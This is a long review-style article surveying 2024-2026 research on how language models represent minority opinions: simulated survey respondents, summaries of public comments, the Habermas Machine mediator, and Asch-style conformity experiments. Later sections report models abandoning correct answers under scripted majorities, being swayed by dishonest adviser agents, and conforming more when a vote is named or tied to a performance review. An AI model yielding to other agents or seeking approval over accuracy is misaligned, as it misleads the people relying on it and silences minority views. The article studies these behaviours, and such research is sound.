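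Simulating individual respondents does not reliably correct the models' average answers either. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave models the profiles of Americans who had answered 30 policy questions in 2021. The models' estimates of public support for a policy were off by an average of 8 percentage points for the best model and 24 for the worst.

A wrong average can inflate a rare view just as easily as it can shrink one. In the question about democracy and the economy, a large majority of Russians held the view that almost disappeared. Wrong averages harm the groups whose views are furthest from the model's leaning, which may be minorities in one country and majorities in another.

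### Too little spread

Evidence that models vary less than people now comes from free-form advice as well as multiple-choice polls. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, built 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who is terrified of layoffs should admit it to a panicking team. Ten people chose between two courses of action for each dilemma. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice, 20 times per dilemma at a sampling temperature of 1, and used another model to sort the replies by which action they recommended.

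On survey questions that divided people about evenly, one model's repeated replies agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on average. Replies from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time, compared with an average of about 62% for ten coin tosses. A user who switches chatbots for another opinion will therefore usually get the same one.

The prompt told the models to commit to one action, so in ordinary use they might present both sides more often. That instruction explains why each reply takes a side, but not why nearly all the replies take the same one. The side they take can also be a minority opinion. Even some of the strongest models went against the majority in 15 to 20% of the dilemmas where people largely agreed. In the layoffs case, nine out of ten people advised hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it.

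Models describe a wider spread of opinion in a group than they express when answering as that group, so a lack of information about other opinions does not fully explain their narrow answers. Liu and colleagues asked models what percentage of a group would choose each answer, and compared those estimates with the probability of each answer when the models were asked to respond as that group. They measured spread by entropy, scaled so that 0 means a single answer and 1 an even split. On the World Values Survey, entropy was 0.77 for people's answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the models' estimates, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the answers models gave as the group. For 37% of questions, the answer a model estimated to be most common was not the one it was most likely to give.

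The stated percentages also had better representativeness scores, 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80. A researcher who scores only those percentages could therefore credit a model with preserving minority opinions that it almost never expresses when asked for an answer. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two distributions. Across six models and three sets of questions, the mixture had nearly the same entropy as human answers and kept the model's own most likely answer 95.6% of the time. It matched human opinion slightly less well than the stated percentages did.

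Personas restore only some of the missing variety in models' answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports on simulated Americans given the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents. Within each party, the simulated answers varied less than real people's. In one survey, the spread was about 60% of the human level for a Gemma model and less than half for a GPT model.

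*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) suggests that some of the narrowing may come from the prediction task itself, because ordinary statistical models trained on survey data also showed reduced variance. If 60% of people with a certain profile agree with a statement, the best single guess for each of them is "agree", so a simulation built from best guesses shows all of them agreeing. The study also tested versions of two models with their safety training removed. Variance rose from 0.85 to 0.90 of the human level for OpenAI's gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3.

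When a model's answers vary too little, they underrepresent minority opinions, and therefore any minority group whose typical view is rare. They also underrepresent people who disagree with the rest of their own group. This lack of variation complicates the baseline for experiments with interacting agents. If 95% of the agents agree before they see anyone else's answer, social feedback has little dissent left to remove, so a near-unanimous result is weak evidence of conformity.

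### Opinions that belong together

A model could match the population's distribution of answers on every question and still underrepresent a minority whose members share several views. Suppose the same 20% of people hold an unusual view about the family and an unusual view about religion. If a model gives each view 20% of the time, but independently, only 4% of its simulated people hold both.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce such links, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. It compared Phi-3, a small Microsoft model given personas, with OpinionGPT. OpinionGPT adds a separate component for each group, trained on Reddit posts by its members. It came closer to people's answers on single questions for eight of the ten groups. Its answers also varied more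 than those of Phi-3 with personas, and often more than people's.

The ranking reversed on the links between questions. Williams and colleagues computed how strongly the answers to each pair of questions rise and fall together across the ten groups, then correlated the models' pattern with the human one. The correlation was 0.16 for personas and 0.09 for OpinionGPT, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human sample and about zero for shuffled data. Both models are small, and the test uses the average answers of groups, so it can't show how well a model combines views within one simulated person. It does show that one method can match people better than another on single questions but worse on how the answers relate to each other.

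### Groups as stereotypes

In 2026 Pew built "digital twins" of its panellists by giving a model each person's profile and earlier answers, and companies already sell synthetic panels. It now matters in practice whether such panels describe groups correctly, and the evidence looks contradictory at first.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models exaggerate how much opinions depend on demographics. Among Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models they explain 60 to 69%. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% in a model. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) finds instead that models make groups look more alike than they are.

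Both can be true, because the share of variation explained depends on the spread within groups as well as the gap between them. If two equally large groups have averages 1 point apart on a scale and a standard deviation of 2 points within each group, group membership explains about 6% of the variation. Suppose a model shrinks the gap to 0.8 points and the standard deviation to 0.4. Membership then explains 50% of the variation, even though the averages are closer, because the simulated members of each group give much more similar answers.

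The results also depend on which groups researchers compare. Models seem to overreact to party labels in particular. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* finds that models exaggerate the differences between parties and understate the variation within them, and Shor and colleagues find that models rely heavily on party whatever the policy. Wang and colleagues found the most severe flattening for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

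Their study covered 14 models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, and two US surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity. Each prompt contained eight of a real person's earlier answers, usually with a demographic profile. The models preserved group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed group differences in attitudes toward government and inequality. Larger models made the same errors.

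Wang and colleagues also paired each respondent's earlier answers with a randomly chosen person's profile, so that they could sort the models' answers either by the label in the prompt or by the respondent's actual group. Sorting by label showed more group differences, so the models were responding more to the label than to the individual. This undermines the common practice of testing synthetic panels by checking whether they reproduce well-known group differences, because a model can pass that test by responding to the label alone.

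Demographic labels can have little effect on a model's answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity shifted a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and the shift was not reliably toward the truth about the new group. The effect of race was the weakest and the most sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

A further possibility is that a model produces about the right amount of difference and assigns it to the wrong groups. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, test for this with answers from the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. They divided respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups, by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and scored the models in three ways:

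- *Accuracy* is the average Wasserstein score over the groups.
- *Adaptability* compares the typical distance between two groups in the model with the typical distance in the survey.
- *Structure* is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is high if the groups that differ most among people also differ most in the model.

Across 164 combinations of model, question and way of asking, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure score was 0.06. A baseline that gave the survey's average answer for every group was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. Of 52 combinations with models in their released form, 43 understated the differences between groups and nine overstated them. Only one of those nine had a structure score above 0.1.

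Training models on survey answers did not make them better at representing differences of opinion within a country. After da Silva and colleagues trained models on answers from Mexico, the models' average moved 0.038 closer to the Mexican average, but their overall score for differences within Mexico fell by 0.010. General training may make this problem worse, since *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that the training models receive after pretraining already increases the flattening of demographic groups.

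Small groups do not always fare worst. Shankar and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of scenarios about Indian religious communities, one positive and one negative, and asked which was more plausible. The model favoured the negative scenarios for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, but the positive ones for Sikhs, Christians and Sufis, as well as for the Hindu majority.

The evidence on rare combinations of traits is similarly mixed. Shor and colleagues argue that models do much worse on groups such as Black Republicans. GPT-3.5 matched the majority position of Black Republicans on half of the 30 policies, compared with 83% for White Republicans. But its average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27 points, against 29 for White Republicans), and the survey included only 121 Black Republicans.

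Stereotyping harms minority groups by attributing to them opinions that their members may not hold, and it also hides minority opinions within every group. In the 2023 example, the view of the 42% of Russians who found sex outside marriage acceptable was almost absent from answers that were supposed to represent Russians.

### Which findings survive a change of wording

Critics of these studies object that a model's answers depend on details that carry no information about opinions. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders. The highest and lowest estimates of support for a policy differed by 6 to 20 percentage points. The standard deviation was only 1 to 4 points, but a researcher who tries one order cannot know where in that range the result falls.

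*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites an earlier test of 43 models on a US census survey, which found that the models' answers depended on the order of the options and had higher entropy than people's answers. The higher entropy seems to contradict the finding of too little spread. Shor and colleagues explain that many models tend to choose whichever option is labelled A, so their answers become nearly uniform once researchers shuffle the options. After shuffling, a model that always picks the first option would appear to represent every opinion equally. In the worked example it would score 0.75, like any other random answer.

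In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that models have a strong bias and low variance on each topic, but that the bias changes randomly from one topic to the next. If so, it makes little sense to look for the group whose opinions a model represents, because the answer depends on the question. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the original results and found a similar pattern in newer models. Where structure scores fell below zero, they were only barely negative, which suggests that the pattern of group differences is missing rather than reversed.

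Claims that models favour one group are the least robust. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues had already found that models that leaned liberal overall gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion. The Western leaning that Durmus and colleagues measured came from a single model, and the gap on religious questions in Asia depends on which distance measure is used. Claims about how much models exaggerate or shrink group differences are also fragile. Da Silva and colleagues found that this measure changed more than their others when they sampled full answers instead of reading answer probabilities.

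The finding that models' answers vary too little is more robust. It appears in answer probabilities, sampled answers and free-form advice, and it is one of the two parts of what Boelaert and colleagues call machine bias. The main exceptions are the percentages that models state on request and the artificial variety created by shuffling the answer options. The finding that models fail to reproduce which groups differ also holds up. Of da Silva and colleagues' three measures, models did worst on this one in at least 156 of 164 cases, however the scores were defined.

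Random errors can still harm minority groups. If the direction of the error changes with every topic, no group can rely on a model to represent it, and the errors can be larger for some groups than for others, as Wang and colleagues found for religion and ethnic origin. Random errors also mean that an agent's leaning on one question poorly predicts its leaning on the next, so researchers studying amplification need to measure individual bias separately for every question before they let agents interact.

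## What happens to minority opinions when models summarise public comments

When a model summarises public comments, the opinions are in its prompt, so anyone can compare them with the summary to see which are missing. Surveys show only indirectly which opinions a model leaves out, because researchers have to compare its answers with those of people polled elsewhere. A model whose own survey answers vary too little could still, in principle, report every view in the comments it receives.

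US federal agencies publish proposed rules and invite the public to comment on them. At least seven agencies report using AI tools to help analyse these comments, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), which collected 42.3 million of them.

### When leaving an opinion out is a mistake

Suppose a city wants to replace its parking meters with a phone app and receives 1,000 comments. In 600 of them people welcome the app, in 370 they complain about the cost of parking, and in the other 30 they point out that the streets around the hospital have no phone signal. If a 200-word summary gave every comment equal space, those 30 would get six words between them, just enough for "no phone signal near the hospital".

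Leaving those words out is reasonable if the council only wants to know how popular the app is, because 3% of the comments hardly change the answer. But it is a failure if the council wants to know what could go wrong, because the objection would matter even if only one person had raised it, whereas the 370th complaint about cost adds almost nothing.

US agencies need to know what could go wrong because courts expect them to respond to significant comments, as Spangher and colleagues explain. The number of people who make a point is a poor guide to its significance. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules, many of them from mass campaigns in which thousands of people submit the same template. Thirty copies of a template may contain only one person's argument, so the researchers group near-identical comments before analysing them.

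Counting missing opinions is therefore not enough to judge a summary. It also helps to ask people whether the summary represents them.

### DeliberationBank

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a large study of how models summarise public opinion in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They put each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, health insurance and refugees, to 300 people in the United States and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.

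Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The opinions and judgements make up the dataset, DeliberationBank.

Collecting human ratings for every pairing of an opinion with a summary would cost too much, so the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict them. On judgements held back from training, its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48 on average, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On representativeness, the score that matters most here, the lead is smaller when general-purpose models are given examples, with DeliberationJudge at 0.47 and GPT-5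 at 0.37 after five worked examples.

The judge then scored summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the prompt grew to about 100, then levelled off.

The order of the comments made no clear difference. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, representativeness neither rose nor fell along the list, although the paper's introduction still includes order bias among its findings.

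### Two definitions of a minority

To look more closely at minority opinions, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the US economy and society, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed respondents' lives.

Respondents first classified themselves. Those who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the US counted as holding a minority opinion, and those who answered "no" or "not sure" did not.

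The researchers also looked for statistical outliers. They used a program to turn each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings lay close together. They then checked whether each opinion had fewer close neighbours than the opinions around it. For tariffs, they ran this check separately among positive, negative and neutral respondents and took the most isolated tenth of each group. For AI, they ran it within each of eight topics.

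The table shows how far the minority's average representativeness score fell below everyone else's.

| Question | Self-declared minority | Statistical outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | up to 0.08 | 0.03 on average |
| AI | about 0.02 | 0.04 on average |

Across all ten original questions, the gap for outliers averaged 0.036, and every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040. When the researchers randomly picked groups of opinions the same size as the outlier group, the gap was about 0.001. The effect is therefore consistent across models, and the outlier group's small size doesn't explain it.

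The gap is also fairly small. One step on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the gaps in the table range from about a sixth to two-thirds of a step. The summaries seem to weaken minority opinions rather than omit them, but an average can't distinguish the two. If one outlier in ten fell from 0.60 to 0.25, which corresponds to the lowest human rating, and the other nine lost nothing, the average gap would also be 0.035.

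The two definitions pick out mostly different people, as fewer than 10% of those who met at least one definition met both. One self-declared dissenter was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, a view many others shared. One outlier used AI for help with fermenting kombucha and did not see this as a minority view. A summary of how AI has changed people's lives can probably leave out kombucha, so some of the measured gap may come from models correctly omitting such details.

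Neither definition quite captures a view that few people hold. People can be wrong about what others think, a point stressed in spiral of silence theory. The outlier test for tariffs works within each stance, so it finds unusual reasons but would miss a rare stance that people defend in the usual way.

The judge is a bigger worry because it supplies every score in the comparison. On two questions not in its training data, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with people's ratings of representativeness fell to 0.20. Tariffs and AI were among its training topics, but outlying opinions are by definition unlike most of its training data. It may give them low scores even when a summary covers them, and the random comparison cannot rule this out because most randomly chosen opinions are ordinary. Asking the people who wrote the outlying opinions to rate the summaries would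 show whether the judge's scores are too low.

All the participants lived in the United States, so the results may not carry over to other countries. The models were also prompted only for an overall summary, with no instruction to include rare views. The gaps therefore reflect the models' default behaviour, and a better prompt might narrow them.

### Deciding what to include before writing

Some remedies separate choosing the opinions from writing the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tried this on film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. A model first recorded each critic's verdict on seven aspects, such as plot, pacing and performances. A separate program then looked for the combination of verdicts with the smallest total distance from the critics' own, and averaged the candidates if several tied. Finally, a language model turned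 the result into prose.

The researchers compared this with a method in which the model merges the reviews itself as it writes. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries from 1 to 10 on criteria including how well they preserved disagreements between critics.

| Model that wrote the summary | Merging while writing | Merging before writing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 8B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.4 | 6.7 |
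| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

The method improved weak models but made the strongest one worse on this measure, so its value for current systems is doubtful. It could also fail the 30 people in the parking example. If the program just adds up the distances, the best compromise on each aspect is the majority's view, since siding with 970 people leaves only 30 in disagreement. An objection that fits none of the aspects chosen in advance, which might include the one about the missing phone signal, would be lost before the writing begins.

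Another option is to give the model a small subset of the original comments. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) proposes choosing a subset that matches the distribution of all the opinions. This stops the majority from taking up more than its share, but a subset of 50 chosen this way from the 1,000 parking comments would contain only one or two about the signal.

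*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) tested selection rules from the theory of elections. The basic rule is *justified representation*. If n people take part and a program selects k opinions, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same opinion must include at least one person who approves of a selected opinion.

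With 1,000 people and ten selected comments, the rule protects only groups of 100 or more, so it doesn't cover the 30 objectors. It would cover them only if the program selected at least 34 comments. Even then the guarantee is weak, because one of the 30 only has to approve of any selected comment, including one unrelated to their objection, such as a complaint about the cost of parking.

A stricter version, *balanced justified representation*, assigns everyone to one of the selected opinions, with nearly equal numbers for each, so one or two popular opinions cannot satisfy the rule alone. Hafid and colleagues add a preference for opinions that differ from those already selected. The program they tested only approximates this combined rule.

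The main data came from Americans discussing protest on Remesh, an online platform. On the two most divisive questions, when the program could pick only two or three opinions, the combined rule usually left the fewest people without one they approved of. Picking the most popular opinions did no better than picking at random, and sometimes did worse. With a larger selection, a rule that maximised only variety could beat the two basic representation rules.

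Applying these rules requires data on who approves of what. Remesh participants vote on some of one another's comments, and software predicts the missing votes. People who write to a government agency usually don't vote on each other's comments, so someone would have to infer all the votes from the text, and a model doing this could lose minority opinions again.

### A mediator that gave dissenters extra weight

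A model can also give minority views more than their share. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Michiel Bakker worked on both this study and DeliberationBank, so the contrast between them does not come from rival research groups.

Participants, usually in groups of five, wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The machine combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and kept the top statements. The participants ranked these to choose a winner, then wrote critiques, and the machine drafted revised statements in the same way.

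The researchers measured the minority's influence by placing every opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. A minority weight of 0.29 means that the statement lies 29% of the way from the majority's position to the minority's. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements matched that share at 0.29. It rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and that the revision then moves toward the objectors. Participants preferred the revised statements about two-thirds of the time.

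The weight describes a statement's overall position but doesn't show which points the statement includes. A statement that the city should introduce the parking app cautiously is closer to the objectors' position than a plain endorsement, but it doesn't mention the hospital. Outside raters saw no clear difference between the machine's statements and those of human mediators in whether they included the minority's view.

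Group size probably explains much of the contrast with DeliberationBank. A lone dissenter in a group of five is 20% of the group and writes a critique that the model reads. The 30 parking objectors are 3% of a crowd and have no chance to reply to an ordinary summary. The machine's designers also trained it to win the agreement of individual participants, while the models in DeliberationBank were only asked for a summary.

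*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) questions whether the result is reliable even for small groups, because the minority's influence holds only on average across the experiments. The minority in a particular group may have none. The paper proposes a proportional veto, which would let a group making up 3% of the participants rule out roughly the 3% of possible statements it likes least.

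The simulated election's results may also depend on the model. In a partial rerun with the open model Gemma 2 9B, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) found no clear benefit from giving the machine more candidate statements. The machine scored 15.54 on a measure of fairness to participants with one candidate and 15.55 with fifty. The rerun did not measure minority weight again. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) questions more generally whether models can predict people's preferences well on contested topics.

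Other objections concern what the machine should aim for. In a letter that Pearce quotes in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg note that different voting procedures can produce very different outcomes from the same opinions. Spang and Coeckelbergh object on other grounds in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. Their point applies to the parking example, where people who need to reach the hospital have more to lose than people who want cheaper parking. Weighting opinions by frequency, however accurately, ignores that difference.

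It is also unclear whether the method would work for a large group. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking a large group's endorsement might produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check a statement based on 1,000 opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements in two further rounds.

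If the 30 parking objectors were seated at random, they would be spread over about 26 tables, and most of those tables would have only one person to raise the problem. That person would be a tenth of the table instead of 3% of the crowd, and could object if the first draft left the signal out. But the objection could still be dropped in the next two rounds of merging, because most of the other tables' statements would not mention it.

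## When a single model gives way to a majority it is shown

At a table of ten, the one person who knows about the missing phone signal has to keep saying so while the other nine say something else. The psychologist Solomon Asch studied this kind of situation in the 1950s, and researchers now run versions of his experiment on language models. They need only show one model a question and what others answered.

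### Asch's experiments on people

Asch showed people a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch. On certain trials, they all named the same wrong line before the real participant spoke. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that participants also gave the wrong answer on about 32% of those trials, while *The power of social influence*, a replication, puts Asch's average at 35%.

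One confederate had little effect, three had nearly the full effect, and adding more made little difference. Unanimity mattered much more than the number of confederates. When a single confederate gave the right answer, the conformity rate fell from about 32% to 5.5%.

Dominic Abrams and colleagues later varied whether the confederates belonged to the participant's own group or another. According to Soffer and colleagues, conformity rose to 58% with confederates from the same group and fell to 8% with those from another.

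### Six frontier models and a made-up consensus

In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou adapted the experiment for six current models: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. They replaced the lines with ten sentences, each missing a word, such as one about hikers who had heard of a "____ view at the top". Each model first filled each blank a hundred times, which showed the words it favoured.

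The researchers then turned the sentences into multiple-choice questions, each offering the two words being compared and two fillers. The model answered each question a hundred times alone, and a hundred times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often. The table shows how much ten such participants raised that word's share against the model's favourite.

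| Word the other participants chose | Average rise in its share |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, with nearly the same meaning as its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

For words the model often wrote itself, even one other participant raised the share by 22 points. The average shifts grew with the number of participants up to five and then barely changed, much as in Asch's experiments. With ten participants, the rise for these words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

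The change could be abrupt. GPT-6 Sol always chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular" when alone. It chose "spectacular" 9% of the time after one participant had picked it, and 99% of the time after two had. But when the model had to choose between "empty" and "full" in a sentence about a gallery, it never chose "full", even after ten participants had. When "sparse" replaced "empty", ten participants raised the share of "full" from 0% to 13%. A consensus could also make a model less likely to choose the majority's answer, but the drop was significant on only two of 396 questions. In one case, "deserted" fell from 43% of a model's choices to 2% after five participants had picked it.

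Most of these shifts were not errors, since "spectacular" is a good word for a view. The models kept answers that were clearly right and gave up preferences among acceptable ones. That is bad for minority opinions, because questions of opinion usually have several acceptable answers. However, filling in a missing word in ten sentences is a narrow test. The consensus always opposed the model's preference, so the experiment shows that an opposing consensus can reverse a preference, but it did not test how much an agreeing one would strengthen it.

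### Peers of the model's own kind, and a lone dissenter

Smaller and older models sometimes give way to a wrong majority even when they can answer correctly on their own. Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on nine tasks. They kept only the questions a model answered correctly alone, then showed it seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time on average, well below the 32% Asch found in people. Each model tended to yield most on the tasks that were hardest for other models.

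The researchers then labelled the participants and told the model which group it belonged to.

| Labels | Majority of the model's own kind | Majority of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green, with no explanation | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Models yielded more often to majorities labelled as their own group than to unlabelled ones, which they followed 13.3% of the time, but the increase was small and, for model families, not statistically significant. Labelling the majority as outsiders had a larger effect, making models less likely to yield, and this effect was largest when the label was an arbitrary colour. Human majorities were the exception, as models followed them about as often as unlabelled ones.

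A single dissenter reduced conformity among Asch's participants but not, on average, among the models. When one of the seven participants gave the right answer, without labels, average conformity did not clearly change (13.3% to 14.1%). Five of the 12 models yielded more often, and the four largest yielded slightly less. Small and medium-sized models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only as the correct participants approached a majority. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024) found something similar in discussions of opinions, where most agents in the minority changed their opinion even when they had a fellow dissenter.

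When participants were labeled by group, a dissenter could increase conformity. If the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct dissenter did not, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4% on average. In the version with AI and human labels, the model sided with the AI majority slightly more often when a lone human gave the right answer (20.0%) than when no human was present (17.4%).

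Most of these effects shrank when the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell by half, to 6.7%, and the labels made little difference.

### Number, skill, length and popularity

Reasoning does not always protect a model, however. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make a decision after reading the advice of five others, and instructed some of the advisers to argue for a particular wrong answer. One set of questions asked about people of different genders, but the text did not contain the answer, so the right reply was that nobody could tell. GPT-4o was right 97% of the time with five honest advisers, 96% with two dishonest ones, 83% with three, 38% with four and 17% with five. OpenAI's reasoning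 model o4-mini fell almost as far, from 97% to 21%.

The instructions probably made these drops larger, because they told the agent to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents". An agent that agreed with five unanimous advisers was therefore partly following instructions. The drops also do not measure stereotyping, because the researchers picked the wrong answer by its position in the list of options.

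Ko and colleagues then varied the dishonest advisers themselves:

- **Skill.** With three dishonest advisers, a small Qwen model got 30% of difficult exam questions right when the advisers ran on the same model, and 23% when they ran on one twice the size.
- **Length.** A single dishonest adviser who wrote three paragraphs instead of a sentence cost the larger Qwen model about 10 points on questions whose text contained the answer.
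- **Rhetoric.** Claims of expertise and a show of logic misled the larger model further on exam questions, but had no such effect on the smaller one.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied opinions instead of facts. In more than 2,500 simulated debates on five contentious topics, agents instructed to hold a centrist position drifted toward the larger side or toward the side with more capable agents. A minority opinion can therefore lose support because few agents hold it, or because the agents who hold it run on a weaker model.

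An opinion can gain support just because it is popular, which psychologists call the *bandwagon effect*. This is a particular concern when developers use a model to judge which of two answers is better, because a line saying which answer most people preferred could sway its choice. A judge that favoured popular answers could pass that bias on to models trained on its preferences.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested a related effect in a simulated vote. They gave six models a made-up record of meetings in which others had repeatedly backed one participant. Four of the models then voted with that participant more often than with a stranger. In three models, some of the influence spread to a stranger wearing the same colour shirt, although in one the effect was reversed.

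### Evidence, pleasing or pattern

Models sometimes change their answers without seeing any others, so a study that counts every change as conformity will overstate it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and kept the ones on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the other answers, the copies changed their own 37% of the time. Of the answers that did not change, 29% switched to another copy's answer once the model saw the others.

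The remaining changes could occur because a model treats other answers as evidence, agrees in order to please, or continues a pattern in the prompt. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished the first two causes in people, calling them *informational* and *normative* influence.

If a model treats answers as evidence, better-informed peers should influence it more. Bito and colleagues tested this with a question that has no right answer, whether a group should display an apple or a banana in a room. They gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that its peers preferred the other. Five of the six models switched more often when the peers had seen the room and noted its lighting and wall colour. The greater influence of skilled advisers and the higher conformity on hard questions also suggest that models treat answers as evidence. But a colour label, which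 gives no information about who is right, raised conformity from 4% to 16%.

If a model agrees in order to please, it should yield more when others can see its vote. Bito and colleagues changed one sentence to make the ballot either named or secret, and four of the six models followed the other voters more often when it was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to this change, but it yielded when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. Evidence cannot explain the difference, because the other voters knew the same amount about the fruit in both versions.

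Still, the result is weaker evidence of pleasing than it seems. People in novels and news reports often go along with a group in public, and a model could reproduce that behaviour without any tendency to seek approval. Soffer and colleagues also point out that preference training favours answers that please the user, and another agent is not the user. In some experiments, the prompt itself encourages pleasing. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), between 55% and 65% of dissenting agents conformed in groups of 10 to 40, but the prompt told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

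A model can continue a pattern without trusting the other participants or seeking their approval. If seven lines end in C, the eighth will most likely end in C too. A direct test would show the model the same answers without attributing them to anyone and check whether it still follows them. Ten participants failed to make GPT-6 Sol choose "full" over "empty", which seems to count against this explanation but does not rule it out. Suppose that a list multiplies the odds of the repeated word by 100. A word that the model chose 20% of the time would rise to 96%, but a one-in-a-million word would rise only to one in ten thousand, and a hundred samples would almost certainly miss it.

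The experiment with labels rules out the model simply copying a repeated letter regardless of colour, because the same letter, repeated seven times, had different effects depending on the colour beside it. But the model could still be continuing a pattern that includes the colour. If six Blue participants answer C and one Green participant answers B, the natural continuation for another Blue participant is C. That would explain why conformity rose from 16.4% to 22.5% in the Blue and Green version when an outsider gave the correct answer.

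Researchers can also examine the internal activity of a model that has given way. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models for facts that take two steps to work out, such as the capital of the country that is home to the Sagrada Familia. Three scripted peers answered "Rome", and nobody mentioned Spain or Italy. The researchers then used the model's internal activity to identify the words it was close to producing. When Qwen3.5-4B had adopted the peers' answer, the unstated intermediate step behind its original answer (here, Spain) was among the top 100 words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated name. The gap was 22 to 24 points in two other models and close to zero in Llama 3.1 8B.

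A model can therefore state the majority's answer while still computing the step that leads to its own. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. The finding suggests that showing a model the majority's answer often changes what it writes without replacing the information behind its first answer.

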